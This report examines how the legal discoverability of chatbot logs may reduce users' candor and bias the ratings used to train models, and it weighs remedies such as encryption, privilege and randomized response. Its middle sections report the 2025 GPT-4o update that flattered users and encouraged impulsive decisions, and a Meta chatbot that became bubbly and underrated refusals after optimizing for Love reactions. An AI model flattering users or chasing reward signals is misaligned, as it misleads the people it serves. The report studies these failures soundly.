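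If the 25% of people who know about subpoenas reacted as strongly as the Texas students said they would, and nobody else reacted, average willingness to disclose would fall from 76% to about 70%, a relative fall of about 8%. This is between Marthews and Tucker's estimate of roughly 10% and Penney's figure of 5% for the same research. The match could easily be a coincidence, because this rough calculation relies on hypothetical answers about therapy from 1982.

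Still, a fall of 5% to 10% in sensitive disclosures is a more reasonable guess than no effect or a collapse. The experiment proposed earlier would need about 2,800 people per group to detect a 10% relative fall in the share of conversations with personal data, or about 11,500 per group to detect a 5% fall.

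## How would lost candor distort training data?

Lost candor would make later models worse if the missing conversations differed from their replacements in ways that matter for training, for example because users keep quiet about answers that went wrong. A fall of 5% to 10% in sensitive disclosures would not by itself do this, because chatbot companies have far more conversations than they can train on and could replace the missing ones.

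### How a chat or a rating reaches a model

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, which can use users' ratings, it learns to give answers that score well.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's unusually detailed account of post-training, describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, filters check users' conversations for safety problems and identifying details. Software then groups the rest by meaning and discards near-duplicates. Meta then adjusts the mix so that, for example, no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations.

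Paid annotators read a conversation with two possible answers, choose the more engaging one, and rewrite poor ones. Their choices are preference data, which Meta uses to train a reward model that gives each answer a score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

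Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.

The chatbot then writes several answers to a real user's prompt, and Meta trains it on the highest-scoring one if the score is good enough. Next, Meta uses reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes more answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

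Users' reactions have a smaller role. Meta trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, click thumbs up, or react in other ways. It found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and used only continuation and thumbs up to help choose training examples.

Training pushes the chatbot toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. When Meta compared the twelfth version of its chatbot with the previous one on user prompts, the reward model scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time. Yet in a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

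### The ratings that helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it because of the trial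 users' response.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

The rollback does not isolate the effect of ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats. Meta ran a cleaner test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. Compared with the version that ignored the prediction, a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions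 by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

Users had given a Love reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, but this was enough to make the chatbot visibly more bubbly. When training put too much weight on predicted Love reactions, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely react to a refusal with Love.

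So a small minority of users can change how a model talks to everyone. Neither case involved fear of the courts, but both make it more important to know which users rate answers.

### What a rating adds to the log

Rating an answer can send the company much more than a click, and can keep the conversation in storage for longer.

| | What the company gets with a rating | How long it may keep this | Can it train on it? |
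|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | No separate period in OpenAI's training policy | Yes, even if the user has opted out |
| Claude | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Gemini with Keep Activity off | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploads | Up to 3 years, instead of 72 hours | Yes |

Anthropic detaches feedback from the user's ID before using it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* Google keeps reviewed feedback separately from the user's account, and specially trained teams read it along with the chats. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, criticizes Anthropic for giving users no general way to withdraw submitted feedback.

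Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but if an employee clicks thumbs up or down, the company may train on that conversation and store it for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*.

These copies add to a user's legal exposure, though probably not much in a case like the father's. The mother's lawyer would struggle to find a chat that no longer has the father's name on it, and can ask him for the original anyway. The added risk comes mainly from bulk demands, like the one that reached the Project Giraffe logs.

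Many users don't know what they send when they rate an answer. Christakis found that at least two of the five chatbots he studied let a single click override a training opt-out without warning the user. Users who don't know this have no reason to avoid clicking, so their ignorance helps protect the training data from distortion. A company that warned its users clearly might get fewer ratings on the most sensitive chats.

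### When the missing ratings are the bad ones

If the father gets bad advice and doesn't rate it, the missing rating can cause selection bias. If he gives it a thumbs up to avoid drawing attention to the conversation, the company has a false rating, which is response bias.

Missing ratings do little harm if they are missing by chance. If a computer fault erased every tenth rating, the rest would show the same pattern slightly less precisely. A company can also correct for gaps that depend on something it can see. If users rate recipes twice as often as legal advice, the company can count each rating of legal advice twice. Gaps are harder to correct when a rating is missing because of what it would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

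Suppose a company asks 1,000 users how its advice on a sensitive subject worked out, and the advice was bad in 200 cases. Users report 90% of the good outcomes but only 60% of the bad ones, because reporting a bad outcome means saying what they did.

| | Bad | Good | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Reported outcomes | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |

Collecting more data does not help. With 840 reports, the 95% confidence interval is 11.9% to 16.7%, which already excludes the true figure. With 840,000 reports, the interval would narrow to 14.2% to 14.4%, and the company would be more confident in the wrong answer.

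The size of the error depends on how often users report bad outcomes compared with good ones:

reported odds of a bad outcome = true odds × (reporting rate for bad outcomes ÷ reporting rate for good outcomes)

Here the true odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 60/90 gives 1 to 6, or 14.3%.

If the company knew the reporting rates, it could correct the error by weighting. Dividing 120 by 0.6 gives 200 bad outcomes, and dividing 720 by 0.9 gives 800 good ones, which restores the true share of 20%. But the company sees only 120 bad reports, 720 good ones and 160 users who didn't answer. It would see the same counts if users had reported 48% of 250 bad outcomes and 96% of 750 good ones, and the true share would then be 25%. The company can be sure only that the share of bad outcomes is between 12%, if everyone who didn't answer had a good outcome, and 28%, if they all had a bad one.

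Real feedback is much sparser than this. If only 1% of users had answered and 14.3% of them had reported bad outcomes, the true share of bad outcomes among all users could be anywhere from 0.14% to 99.1%.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show that chatbot ratings generally have this problem, because a company has two equations for three unknowns. They tested corrections on a public dataset with simulated ratings, in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to give feedback. Although 62.5% of the answers were actually satisfactory, only 26.2% of the ratings were positive. Adding rough assumptions about how often users respond raised the estimate to 54.8%, with an uncertainty range of 37.6% to 72.0%.

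In their simulation, unlike the invented example, unhappy users give more feedback than happy ones. This is probably right for most chats, since an answer that doesn't work is annoying. But legal exposure could still distort the comparison between topics. Suppose 20% of answers are bad on every topic. Users are normally 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, but only 1.25 times as likely on sensitive topics. Bad answers would then make up 38% of the ratings on ordinary topics and 24% on sensitive ones. A company that focused on improving the topics with the worst ratings would neglect the sensitive ones.

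News of a court ruling could make people less willing to complain about legal advice even if the feedback buttons stay the same. Morandi and Viswanathan's correction might not catch this change, because they argue that a company can keep using the same assumptions about its users as long as the buttons don't change.

The actual effect of legal exposure may be much smaller than in these examples. The earlier guess was that it reduces sensitive disclosures by 5% to 10%. If it reduced reports of bad outcomes by the same amount, and people otherwise reported good and bad outcomes equally often, a true 20% share of bad outcomes would appear as 19.2% to 18.4%. That error of 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points is smaller than those Morandi and Viswanathan simulated, which ranged from 2.5 to 43 points.

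Response bias can distort the data as much as missing answers do. If all 1,000 users answered but 30% of the 200 with bad outcomes reported good ones, the company would count 140 bad outcomes, or 14% instead of 20%. With a response rate of 100%, it would have little reason to suspect a problem.

False details in a prompt cause a different error. If the father asks about a "friend" who drinks, ChatGPT may explain how to support a friend through a custody dispute. He might give this good answer a thumbs down because it doesn't help him. A reward model trained on his rating would learn to score the answer low for the question he typed.

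### When the wrong answer wins

To train a chatbot, a company mainly needs to know which of two answers is better, not how often each fails. If users hide the same proportion of failures whichever answer they get, the better answer will still have fewer reported failures. The company will underestimate how often its chatbot gives bad advice, but training will still favor the better answer.

The ranking of two answers can change if one's failures are more embarrassing or incriminating than the other's. In another invented example, people ask a chatbot what to do when the police want to question them. One answer is to say nothing and call a lawyer, which turns out badly for 15% of users. The other offers tactics for handling the interview and turns out badly for 20%. Users who stayed silent have nothing to hide, so they report failures as readily as successes. Those who tried the tactics report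 failures half as often as successes, because they would have to describe what they told the police. The reported failure rates are then 15% for calling a lawyer and 11.1% for the tactics. A reward model trained on these reports would score the worse advice higher.

The Love reactions show that a similar distortion can occur even when users don't fear disclosure. Han and colleagues' reward model already scored refusals too low, and refusals are often the most cautious answers. If users also hid the failures of bolder advice, both errors would push the model toward less caution.

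### Which subjects would suffer most

No study appears to have measured such errors on particular subjects, so what follows is inference. The risk is highest on subjects where a truthful account could be used against the user and the right answer depends on the fact the user leaves out.

Crime meets both conditions, and the Texas students said it was among the subjects they would hold back on most. If guilty users stay silent, the remaining questions about crime will come disproportionately from novelists, students and curious people. A model trained on those questions might treat a real confession as a hypothetical and explain the law in general terms when it should tell the person to stop typing and call a lawyer.

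Immigration could be as badly affected, because the user's opponent is the government. Someone who has overstayed a visa might ask about flying home for a funeral without mentioning the overstay. A model trained on many such chats could learn to give advice on tickets and passports without asking about immigration status, even though leaving the country could prevent the person from returning. People badly harmed by this advice would have good reason not to report it.

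Most health questions carry little legal risk, but some are dangerous to answer when the user withholds a relevant fact. If the father asks about sleeping pills and doesn't mention alcohol, a standard answer could harm him. Abortion is the clearest case of legal fear, given what Kaleva and colleagues heard from women in states that ban it. If those women stop asking, the training data would contain fewer examples of how people there describe a miscarriage or a complication.

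A victim of domestic abuse may leave out the violence because she fears her partner will see the chat or use it in a custody case. If she asks only how to stop the arguments, advice about communicating better may get high ratings. A later model trained on those ratings could then give the same advice without first asking whether the user is safe.

An employee planning to complain about a manager might not admit to a chatbot that they copied company files. The model might then encourage a confident complaint without warning that the employer could countersue.

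These subjects are a small part of chatbot use but still account for many messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume. Companies are therefore unlikely to run out of personal conversations. They are more likely to lack the rare, incriminating ones in which the usual advice is wrong.

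### Who opts out of training?

No published study appears to compare the chats of people who opt out of training with those of people who don't, or to measure how opt-outs change a chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's own data but excluded users who had opted out and conversations that users had deleted. They did not report how many conversations this removed. Their figures could therefore understate how often people discuss sensitive subjects with ChatGPT, if worried users opt out or delete more often.

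Research on privacy controls gives only hints about who opts out. Fourteen percent of the people Kwesi and colleagues asked said they had used the training opt-out in emotional conversations, which is enough to distort the training data if they discuss different things from the rest.

Whether people use privacy settings seems to depend as much on awareness and convenience as on worry. Nezhad and colleagues' ten students had ignored the training and memory settings until a panel made them visible. Eight then explored the settings, and five used at least one. ChatGPT's early opt-out discouraged participants interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), who had to give up their chat history or find a form through a link in a help article. OpenAI separated the history and training settings in 2024, but *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' policies,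 found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta.

If the people who opt out are mostly those who know where the setting is, they may be more technically skilled than other users but no more likely to have something to hide. The training data would then lose some expert questions rather than confessions. If they are mostly people with sensitive problems, the loss would be closer to the one in the invented example. Existing studies don't establish which case is more common.

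The closest measurement of how opt-outs affect a model comes from websites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared small language models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out of collection by AI companies. Respecting the opt-outs barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made them worse at biomedical subjects. Published articles are very different from private chats, and these opt-outs affected pre-training rather than ratings. Still, the result is a reason to check particular subjects for harm that a model's average score might not reveal.

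### Can companies do without candid users?

Companies have other sources of training data, and these could make up for much of what guarded users withhold.

Paid raters are the most important check on this distortion. At Meta, annotators supplied the main reward signal, and they have no reason to hide a bad answer to someone else's question. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Such ratings would prevent most of the error in the invented example, which arose because only the users could report what had happened. But a rater sees only the conversation, not its consequences. If the father left out his drinking, a rater would probably approve of an answer that ignored it.

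Human review may also discourage candor. In 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If users come to believe the allegation, a company that replaces ratings with more reviewers may make the chats themselves somewhat less candid.

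Companies can also infer satisfaction from what users do. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to detect signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, it found more than four good interactions for every bad one. The ratio was above seven for self-expression (including relationships, small talk and role play) and 2.7 for technical help. ChatGPT may be better at personal conversation than at technical work, or users may be less likely to complain about it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) also points out that behavior is a more reliable sign of satisfaction in some conversations than in others. People often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy part of an open-ended conversation, even if they liked it.

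Synthetic data, meaning examples that an AI model writes or scores, can cover situations that users won't describe. The dataset in Morandi and Viswanathan's test relied on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could have a model write thousands of custody questions in which a parent admits to drinking, without putting a real parent at risk. But someone has to know that these cases are missing and what a good answer would be. Models that score answers also have biases, such as favoring longer ones.

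Expert tests are probably the best safeguard, because a lawyer can write a case that includes the incriminating fact and check the chatbot's advice. But tests help only if the company acts on them, as the sycophancy episode shows. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when its trials with users look good.

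Another possible reply, which is partly true, is that users' candor in sensitive chats makes no difference because filters remove those chats before training. Meta filters for both privacy and safety, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information. An extreme case is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and improved with the public's thumbs ratings. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), its users had to agree not to include any personal information.

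But a filter that looks for names and other identifiers might leave the subject matter in place. The father's account of his drinking could stay in the data once his name and town were removed. Filtering could even worsen the distortion caused by users' caution. If a filter discards his candid message because it contains too many private details, but keeps a more guarded parent's vague version, vague questions will make up a larger share of the training data than of the questions users asked.

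## What could restore candor, and at what cost?

A remedy can restore candor only if users know about it and trust it. The most protective remedies tend to keep conversations out of training. Under one of them, the father might tell a chatbot about his drinking and get better advice, but the conversation wouldn't be used to train later models.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Could users notice and trust it? | Training data lost | Evidence lost |
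|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Demands that arrive after deletion | They see the chat disappear from the app, but can't check the company's servers | Little, if the company trains before deleting | Older chats |
| De-identification | Recognition in bulk disclosures, in part | Rarely | Details that identify people | Little in suits about the product |
| Processing on the user's device | Demands to the company | Yes, the chatbot works offline | All of it | The company's copy |
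| Encryption the company can't undo | Demands to the company | Only by trusting experts who check it | Nearly all of it | The company's copy, and sometimes every copy |
| Statutory privilege | Use of covered chats as evidence, whoever holds them | Only if someone tells them | None, unless the law also bars the company from using the chats | Covered chats, apart from exceptions |
| Warning | Uninformed disclosure | Yes | Whatever users then withhold | Whatever users then withhold |
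| Randomized ratings | Conclusions about one person's rating | Best if users control the chance element | Precision | Proof that a particular user complained |

Courts often get chats from the user's own phone or account. If the father has a relevant chat saved there, only a privilege would let him refuse to hand it over.

### Shorter retention

In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, cited by Christakis, 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information.

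If ChatGPT erased every chat after 30 days, and the mother's lawyer asked for the father's chats six months after he wrote about his drinking, neither he nor OpenAI would still have the conversation. They would still have it if the lawyer asked after ten days. A preservation order like the one in 2025 would override the limit. The father also can't safely rely on automatic deletion now, because he is already in a custody case and has a duty to preserve relevant chats. A judge could penalize him for letting them expire.

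A company would lose little training data, because it could train on most chats within the 30 days. It would miss some delayed feedback, such as a user returning to an old conversation months later to say the advice had failed.

The loss of evidence could be a bigger drawback. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, so a strict 30-day retention limit would have erased that account's chats long before anyone sued. A company could exempt chats that its safety systems flag, as Anthropic does, but it would then keep some of the most sensitive conversations the longest.

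Since October 20, 2026, OpenAI has also let members of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces lock a conversation behind a four-digit PIN, which hides the chat without deleting it (OpenAI, 2026). The employer's or school's retention rules still apply, and locked chats remain in its compliance logs. The lock could make people more candid if they mainly fear someone picking up their phone. But it adds no protection from a subpoena, and anyone who thought it did would say more under that false impression.

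### De-identification

Removing names protects people in a bulk disclosure only if the remaining details don't identify them. Suppose 1,000 fathers in a county each have one custody hearing in a year, and the hearings are spread evenly over 250 court days. The date of the hearing narrows the list to four men, and the children's ages probably narrow it to one.

Identifying someone from de-identified text used to take a patient human reader. Li and colleagues warn that AI agents with web search have made it easier to re-identify people from detailed chatbot interviews. Logs that a company de-identified several years ago may therefore be easier to trace to individuals now.

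Stronger redaction also makes data less useful. Judge Wang called OpenAI's heavily redacted sample unusable. In training data, replacing the children's ages with a placeholder would hide the family better, but it would also remove a fact that good custody advice depends on.

De-identification also doesn't protect the father from a lawyer who wants his chats in particular, and he usually can't see it happen. Showing him the edits might help, though in Li and colleagues' experiment, people with the AI editing tool felt no more in control than those without it.

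### Chats the company can't read

The simplest way to keep a conversation from a company is to run the chatbot on one's own device. *A Chatbot With Privacy in Mind* (Anderson, 2026) reviews Private LLM, an app that runs freely available AI models offline on Apple devices. Users can test the main privacy claim by turning off the internet connection and seeing whether the chatbot still answers, which makes this the easiest remedy for an ordinary person to check. However, models small enough for a phone are less capable than the best ones in data centers, and police who search the phone may still find the chats.

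Chats on a company's servers are harder to protect because the model needs the unencrypted text to answer. The company therefore can't just encrypt messages the way WhatsApp does between two people. It can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server's hardware whose contents even the server's operator can't read. The user's app first checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running there, then encrypts the message so that only the sealed part can decode it. The answer comes back encrypted too. If the system keeps nothing afterward, the company has no readable log to hand over.

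Several companies had deployed such systems by late 2026. Apple introduced one for its AI features in 2024, according to Christakis. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, promising that it can't see these conversations and that they disappear by default. Jungco (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* that the mode launched on May 13 and that Meta can't save the conversations either.

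In October, the browser company Brave added similar protection to its Leo chatbot, but only for one model, GLM 5.3 Flash. According to Sudhanshu K's *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (2026), Brave combines sealed hardware with Oblivious HTTP, a relay system that separates a user's internet address from the content of a request. In *Lumo*, the privacy company Proton promises that its chatbot keeps no logs, only the user's device can decode saved chats, and users' data is never used for training.

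OpenAI has been slower to offer this to consumers. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). While fighting the Times's demand for logs, OpenAI also described a long-term plan to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company couldn't read them.

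The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that the company running such a system may still be able to read anything that leaves the sealed environment, for example for long-term memory, outside tools or human safety review. The company could also weaken the protection later, for business reasons or under government pressure. Most users can't inspect the hardware, so their trust depends on outside experts. Many of the people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed didn't understand what it meant to run a chatbot on their own device.

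Christakis proposes a broader remedy called Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled space for subjects such as health. By default, the company would not train on these chats, use them for advertising or let staff read them routinely. It would delete them quickly and keep any personalization separate from the rest of the service. Unlike most temporary chats, Sealed Mode could remember a patient's history from one conversation to the next. Christakis argues that these protections must be independently verifiable, or Sealed Mode would be only a marketing label.

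Sealed Mode would probably increase candor more than a setting buried in a menu, because people would see the label just when they had something sensitive to say. But it would also remove the most truthful health conversations from the training data. A company could ask users afterward to donate an edited copy, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so selection bias would return.

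### Detecting misuse without a readable log

Companies also use logs to catch people who misuse their models. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be innocent, but together they might point to a planned attack.

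Anthropic gave a similar reason for requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. In an August 2026 risk report, it predicted that the requirement would be unpopular with customers and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI didn't follow, and that month its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations while the text stays on the customer's systems. In another version still under development, OpenAI would store the text, but the customer would hold the encryption keys. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity. A customer who disputes a warning can send OpenAI the conversation.

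If this works as described, a company can detect many threats without keeping a readable log. It may still have trouble judging whether a warning is right, and police who wanted the text would have to get it from the customer. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start rolling it out more widely in September. The system is designed for eligible business and API customers and excludes ordinary ChatGPT plans. It therefore mostly protects people whose chats OpenAI doesn't train on by default, so greater candor among them would do little to improve later models.

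### Losing the evidence of a chatbot's mistakes

Logs that could incriminate a user can also show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. When Meta launched Incognito Chat, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's fatal overdose. The teenager had asked ChatGPT whether he could safely take two drugs together, and the suit alleges that its incorrect answer led to his death. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) observes that plaintiffs in such cases have relied on logs they recovered, without which they would have far less evidence.

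Meta's mode is text-only, and WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said it would refuse harmful or illegal requests. But safeguards sometimes fail, and once a conversation disappears, a user's family may be unable to prove what the chatbot said. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward said questions to an AI should stay private, but warned of a lack of accountability for its answers.

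A company could reduce this problem by letting users keep an encrypted copy that it can't read. A user harmed by bad advice could then show the conversation to a lawyer, and so could a family with access to the user's device. This would help less when the user harmed someone else. The families in Tumbler Ridge had no control over the shooter's account, so they would have needed to find her copy and a way to unlock it. An opponent in a legal dispute could also request the saved copy, so keeping the evidence would leave users with some legal exposure.

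### A privilege for conversations with AI

The one-sentence privilege in the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have protected a person's communication with an AI if the same request for advice would have been privileged with a human professional. The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to have a "full and frank conversation" to get the best medical or legal advice, including about things they may have done wrong. A House committee approved the bill 6–0 (Sievers, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*, 2026). It passed the House in February but was dead by June 14, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

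The bill had no exceptions of its own, but a court might have applied the existing exceptions to attorney-client privilege, such as the one for people who ask a lawyer to help with a planned fraud. Courts would have found it harder to decide how the bill applied to a chat that mixed legal questions with ordinary ones, or whether the AI company could claim the privilege on a user's behalf. Kolodin wanted the courts to work out the details because he thought a part-time legislature was poorly placed to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

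Other bills would restrict what companies do with chats. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists proposals in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont to restrict training on minors' data, and in Florida, New York and Utah to limit data sharing. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a proposal in Congress to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. A sales ban alone would probably not keep the father's chats out of court, because complying with a subpoena is not a sale.

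The best argument for a privilege concerns people who can't get a lawyer's help. Roth and Wexler describe public defenders in San Francisco who had so many clients that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases. Some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer and must judge a plea offer or prepare a cross-examination themselves. If prosecutors could read such a defendant's chats before trial, they would learn the defense strategy, but they couldn't read the same prompts if a lawyer had typed them. Roth and Wexler would begin by applying existing protections, but this argument also supports a new statute.

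Many people confide in chatbots without knowing about subpoenas. The argument that a privilege deprives courts of little evidence, because people would not have made the damaging statements without it, is therefore less convincing for chatbots. By the earlier rough estimate from the Texas therapy study, about 70 in every 100 people would confide something sensitive today, when only a quarter know about subpoenas. If everyone knew about and trusted a privilege, this would rise to 76, but courts could lose access to all 76 conversations, including the 70 they can obtain now.

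If everyone knew that chatbot logs can be subpoenaed, the same privilege would raise the number from 53 to 76, so the case for the privilege grows stronger as more people learn about the risk. Most of these conversations would never matter in court. The figures also don't include the value of the advice, which a legislature would have to weigh against the lost evidence.

Some of that evidence would be important. Roth and Wexler say that prompts in which a suspect in recent Florida shootings asked how best to conceal the crime should undoubtedly remain available. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that an AI privilege would need rules for imminent threats and public safety, in addition to the usual exception for crime or fraud. It also warns of "privilege laundering", in which people run ordinary documents through a chatbot just to hide them from an opponent.

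A privilege could also shield an AI company from the consequences of its chatbot's mistakes. The privilege would presumably belong to the user, so a user suing over bad advice could waive it, but other victims couldn't. The Supreme Court held in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998) that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If an AI privilege also survived the user's death, the Tumbler Ridge families might have needed an exception to see the shooter's chats. A statute could prevent this by exempting lawsuits about what a chatbot told someone.

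*Against an AI Privilege* (Robbins, 2025) considers the argument that a privilege would promote candor and autonomy, but rejects a privilege as premature under current technological, social and institutional conditions. Part of the difficulty is that AI companies have no professional duties like those of lawyers and therapists. A company would also find it hard to justify keeping a conversation from a court while using it for training or advertising. The International Center for Law & Economics concludes that a credible privilege might require companies to be technically unable, or legally forbidden, to read protected chats. Companies could therefore lose those chats as training data.

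Peter Swire, a lawyer quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, could imagine a privilege in limited circumstances, with a "clear announcement" that the chatbot was about to act as an attorney or doctor. This would cover fewer conversations than Altman's proposal, but users would know when they were protected. If users don't know about a privilege, courts lose evidence and users are no more candid. The University of Chicago Law School is approaching the problem through product design. *The AI Lab's New Term* (UChicago AI Lab, 2026) announced on December 1 that the lab's students would build a platform meant to protect conversations with an AI as well as those with a lawyer, doctor or therapist.

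### Warning people before they type

Google already warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information. Christakis recommends that other companies also say clearly that humans may review chats, but he doubts that warnings are enough while a chatbot's fluent, personal tone still encourages people to confide in it. He also argues, citing a European Data Protection Board report, that warnings can shift responsibility from the company to the user.

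A warning can reduce candor by letting users make an informed choice about what to disclose. If a woman tells a chatbot about her depression believing that medical privacy law protects the chat, she hasn't accepted the risk of a subpoena, because she doesn't know about it. Once a warning corrects her, she can make an informed choice to confide or to leave something out, though leaving something out gives the chatbot less to work with. A company that judged the warning only by how much users disclosed would count it as a failure if she held back.

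Under the same assumptions as before, drawn from the Texas study, a warning that everyone read and believed would reduce the number of people who confide from about 70 in 100 to 53. The real drop would probably be smaller, because people skip notices and get used to them.

A better warning would distinguish people by their level of risk. "Courts can obtain your chats" could frighten someone with no legal dispute, whose chats a court is very unlikely to see. "If you are in a lawsuit or expect one, the other side may be able to ask for this conversation" would alert the father without alarming as many others. The warning could also suggest, for example, that he talk to a lawyer first.

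If a company relies on its servers to detect a sensitive subject, it has already received the first message by the time it can warn the user. Software on the user's device could check a draft before it is sent, much as the panel in Nezhad and colleagues' experiment did. If the user is in a suicidal crisis, though, the software should show sources of help and leave out any legal warning that might stop the person from asking for it.

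Legislators have mostly required other kinds of notice. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* reports that early laws in California and New York focused on telling users that they were talking to an AI and on safety measures such as crisis hotlines. Many 2026 bills would repeat the disclosure during the conversation, and some of the requirements have raised free speech questions. In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed separate reminders that a chatbot is neither human nor a professional, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. A user who learns that a chatbot isn't a lawyer may still not realize that an opponent in a lawsuit can request the chat.

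### Ratings that don't reveal the user's answer

Randomized response could restore candor in ratings. Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965 as a way to ask embarrassing survey questions without learning any one person's true answer. A chatbot company could use it to ask users, "Was this answer bad?"

Before answering, each user tosses two coins in private. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, the user gives the opposite of the true answer. Otherwise the user tells the truth. The company never sees the coins, so it can't tell whether a particular "yes" is true. But it knows how often people give the opposite answer, so it can correct the total number of yeses.

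Suppose 1,000 users respond and the chatbot's answer was actually bad for 200 of them. The average result would be:

| | Respond "yes" | Respond "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was bad | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Answer was good | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

If *p* is the true share of bad answers, the expected share of "yes" responses is:

0.75 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5 × *p*

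The company sees that 35% of responses are "yes", so it calculates that (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 20% of people had a bad answer. Only 150 of the 350 people who responded "yes" had one, so the chance that any one of them did is about 43%. Someone who responded "no" still has a 7.7% chance of having had a bad answer.

This protection is partial. A "yes" still raises the probability of a bad answer from 20% to 43%, and someone who already thought it 50% likely would raise their estimate to 75%. The protection also weakens if a user rates the same answer repeatedly with new coin tosses, because the true response tends to come up more often.

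The randomness makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 direct, truthful responses, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. With randomized response it is about 5.9 points, and matching the direct method's precision takes about 5.7 times as many responses:

(0.35 × 0.65 / 0.5²) / (0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 5.7

A large chatbot company could probably manage this. More responses would bring the estimate closer to the truth, whereas in the earlier missing-data example they only made the company more confident in the wrong figure.

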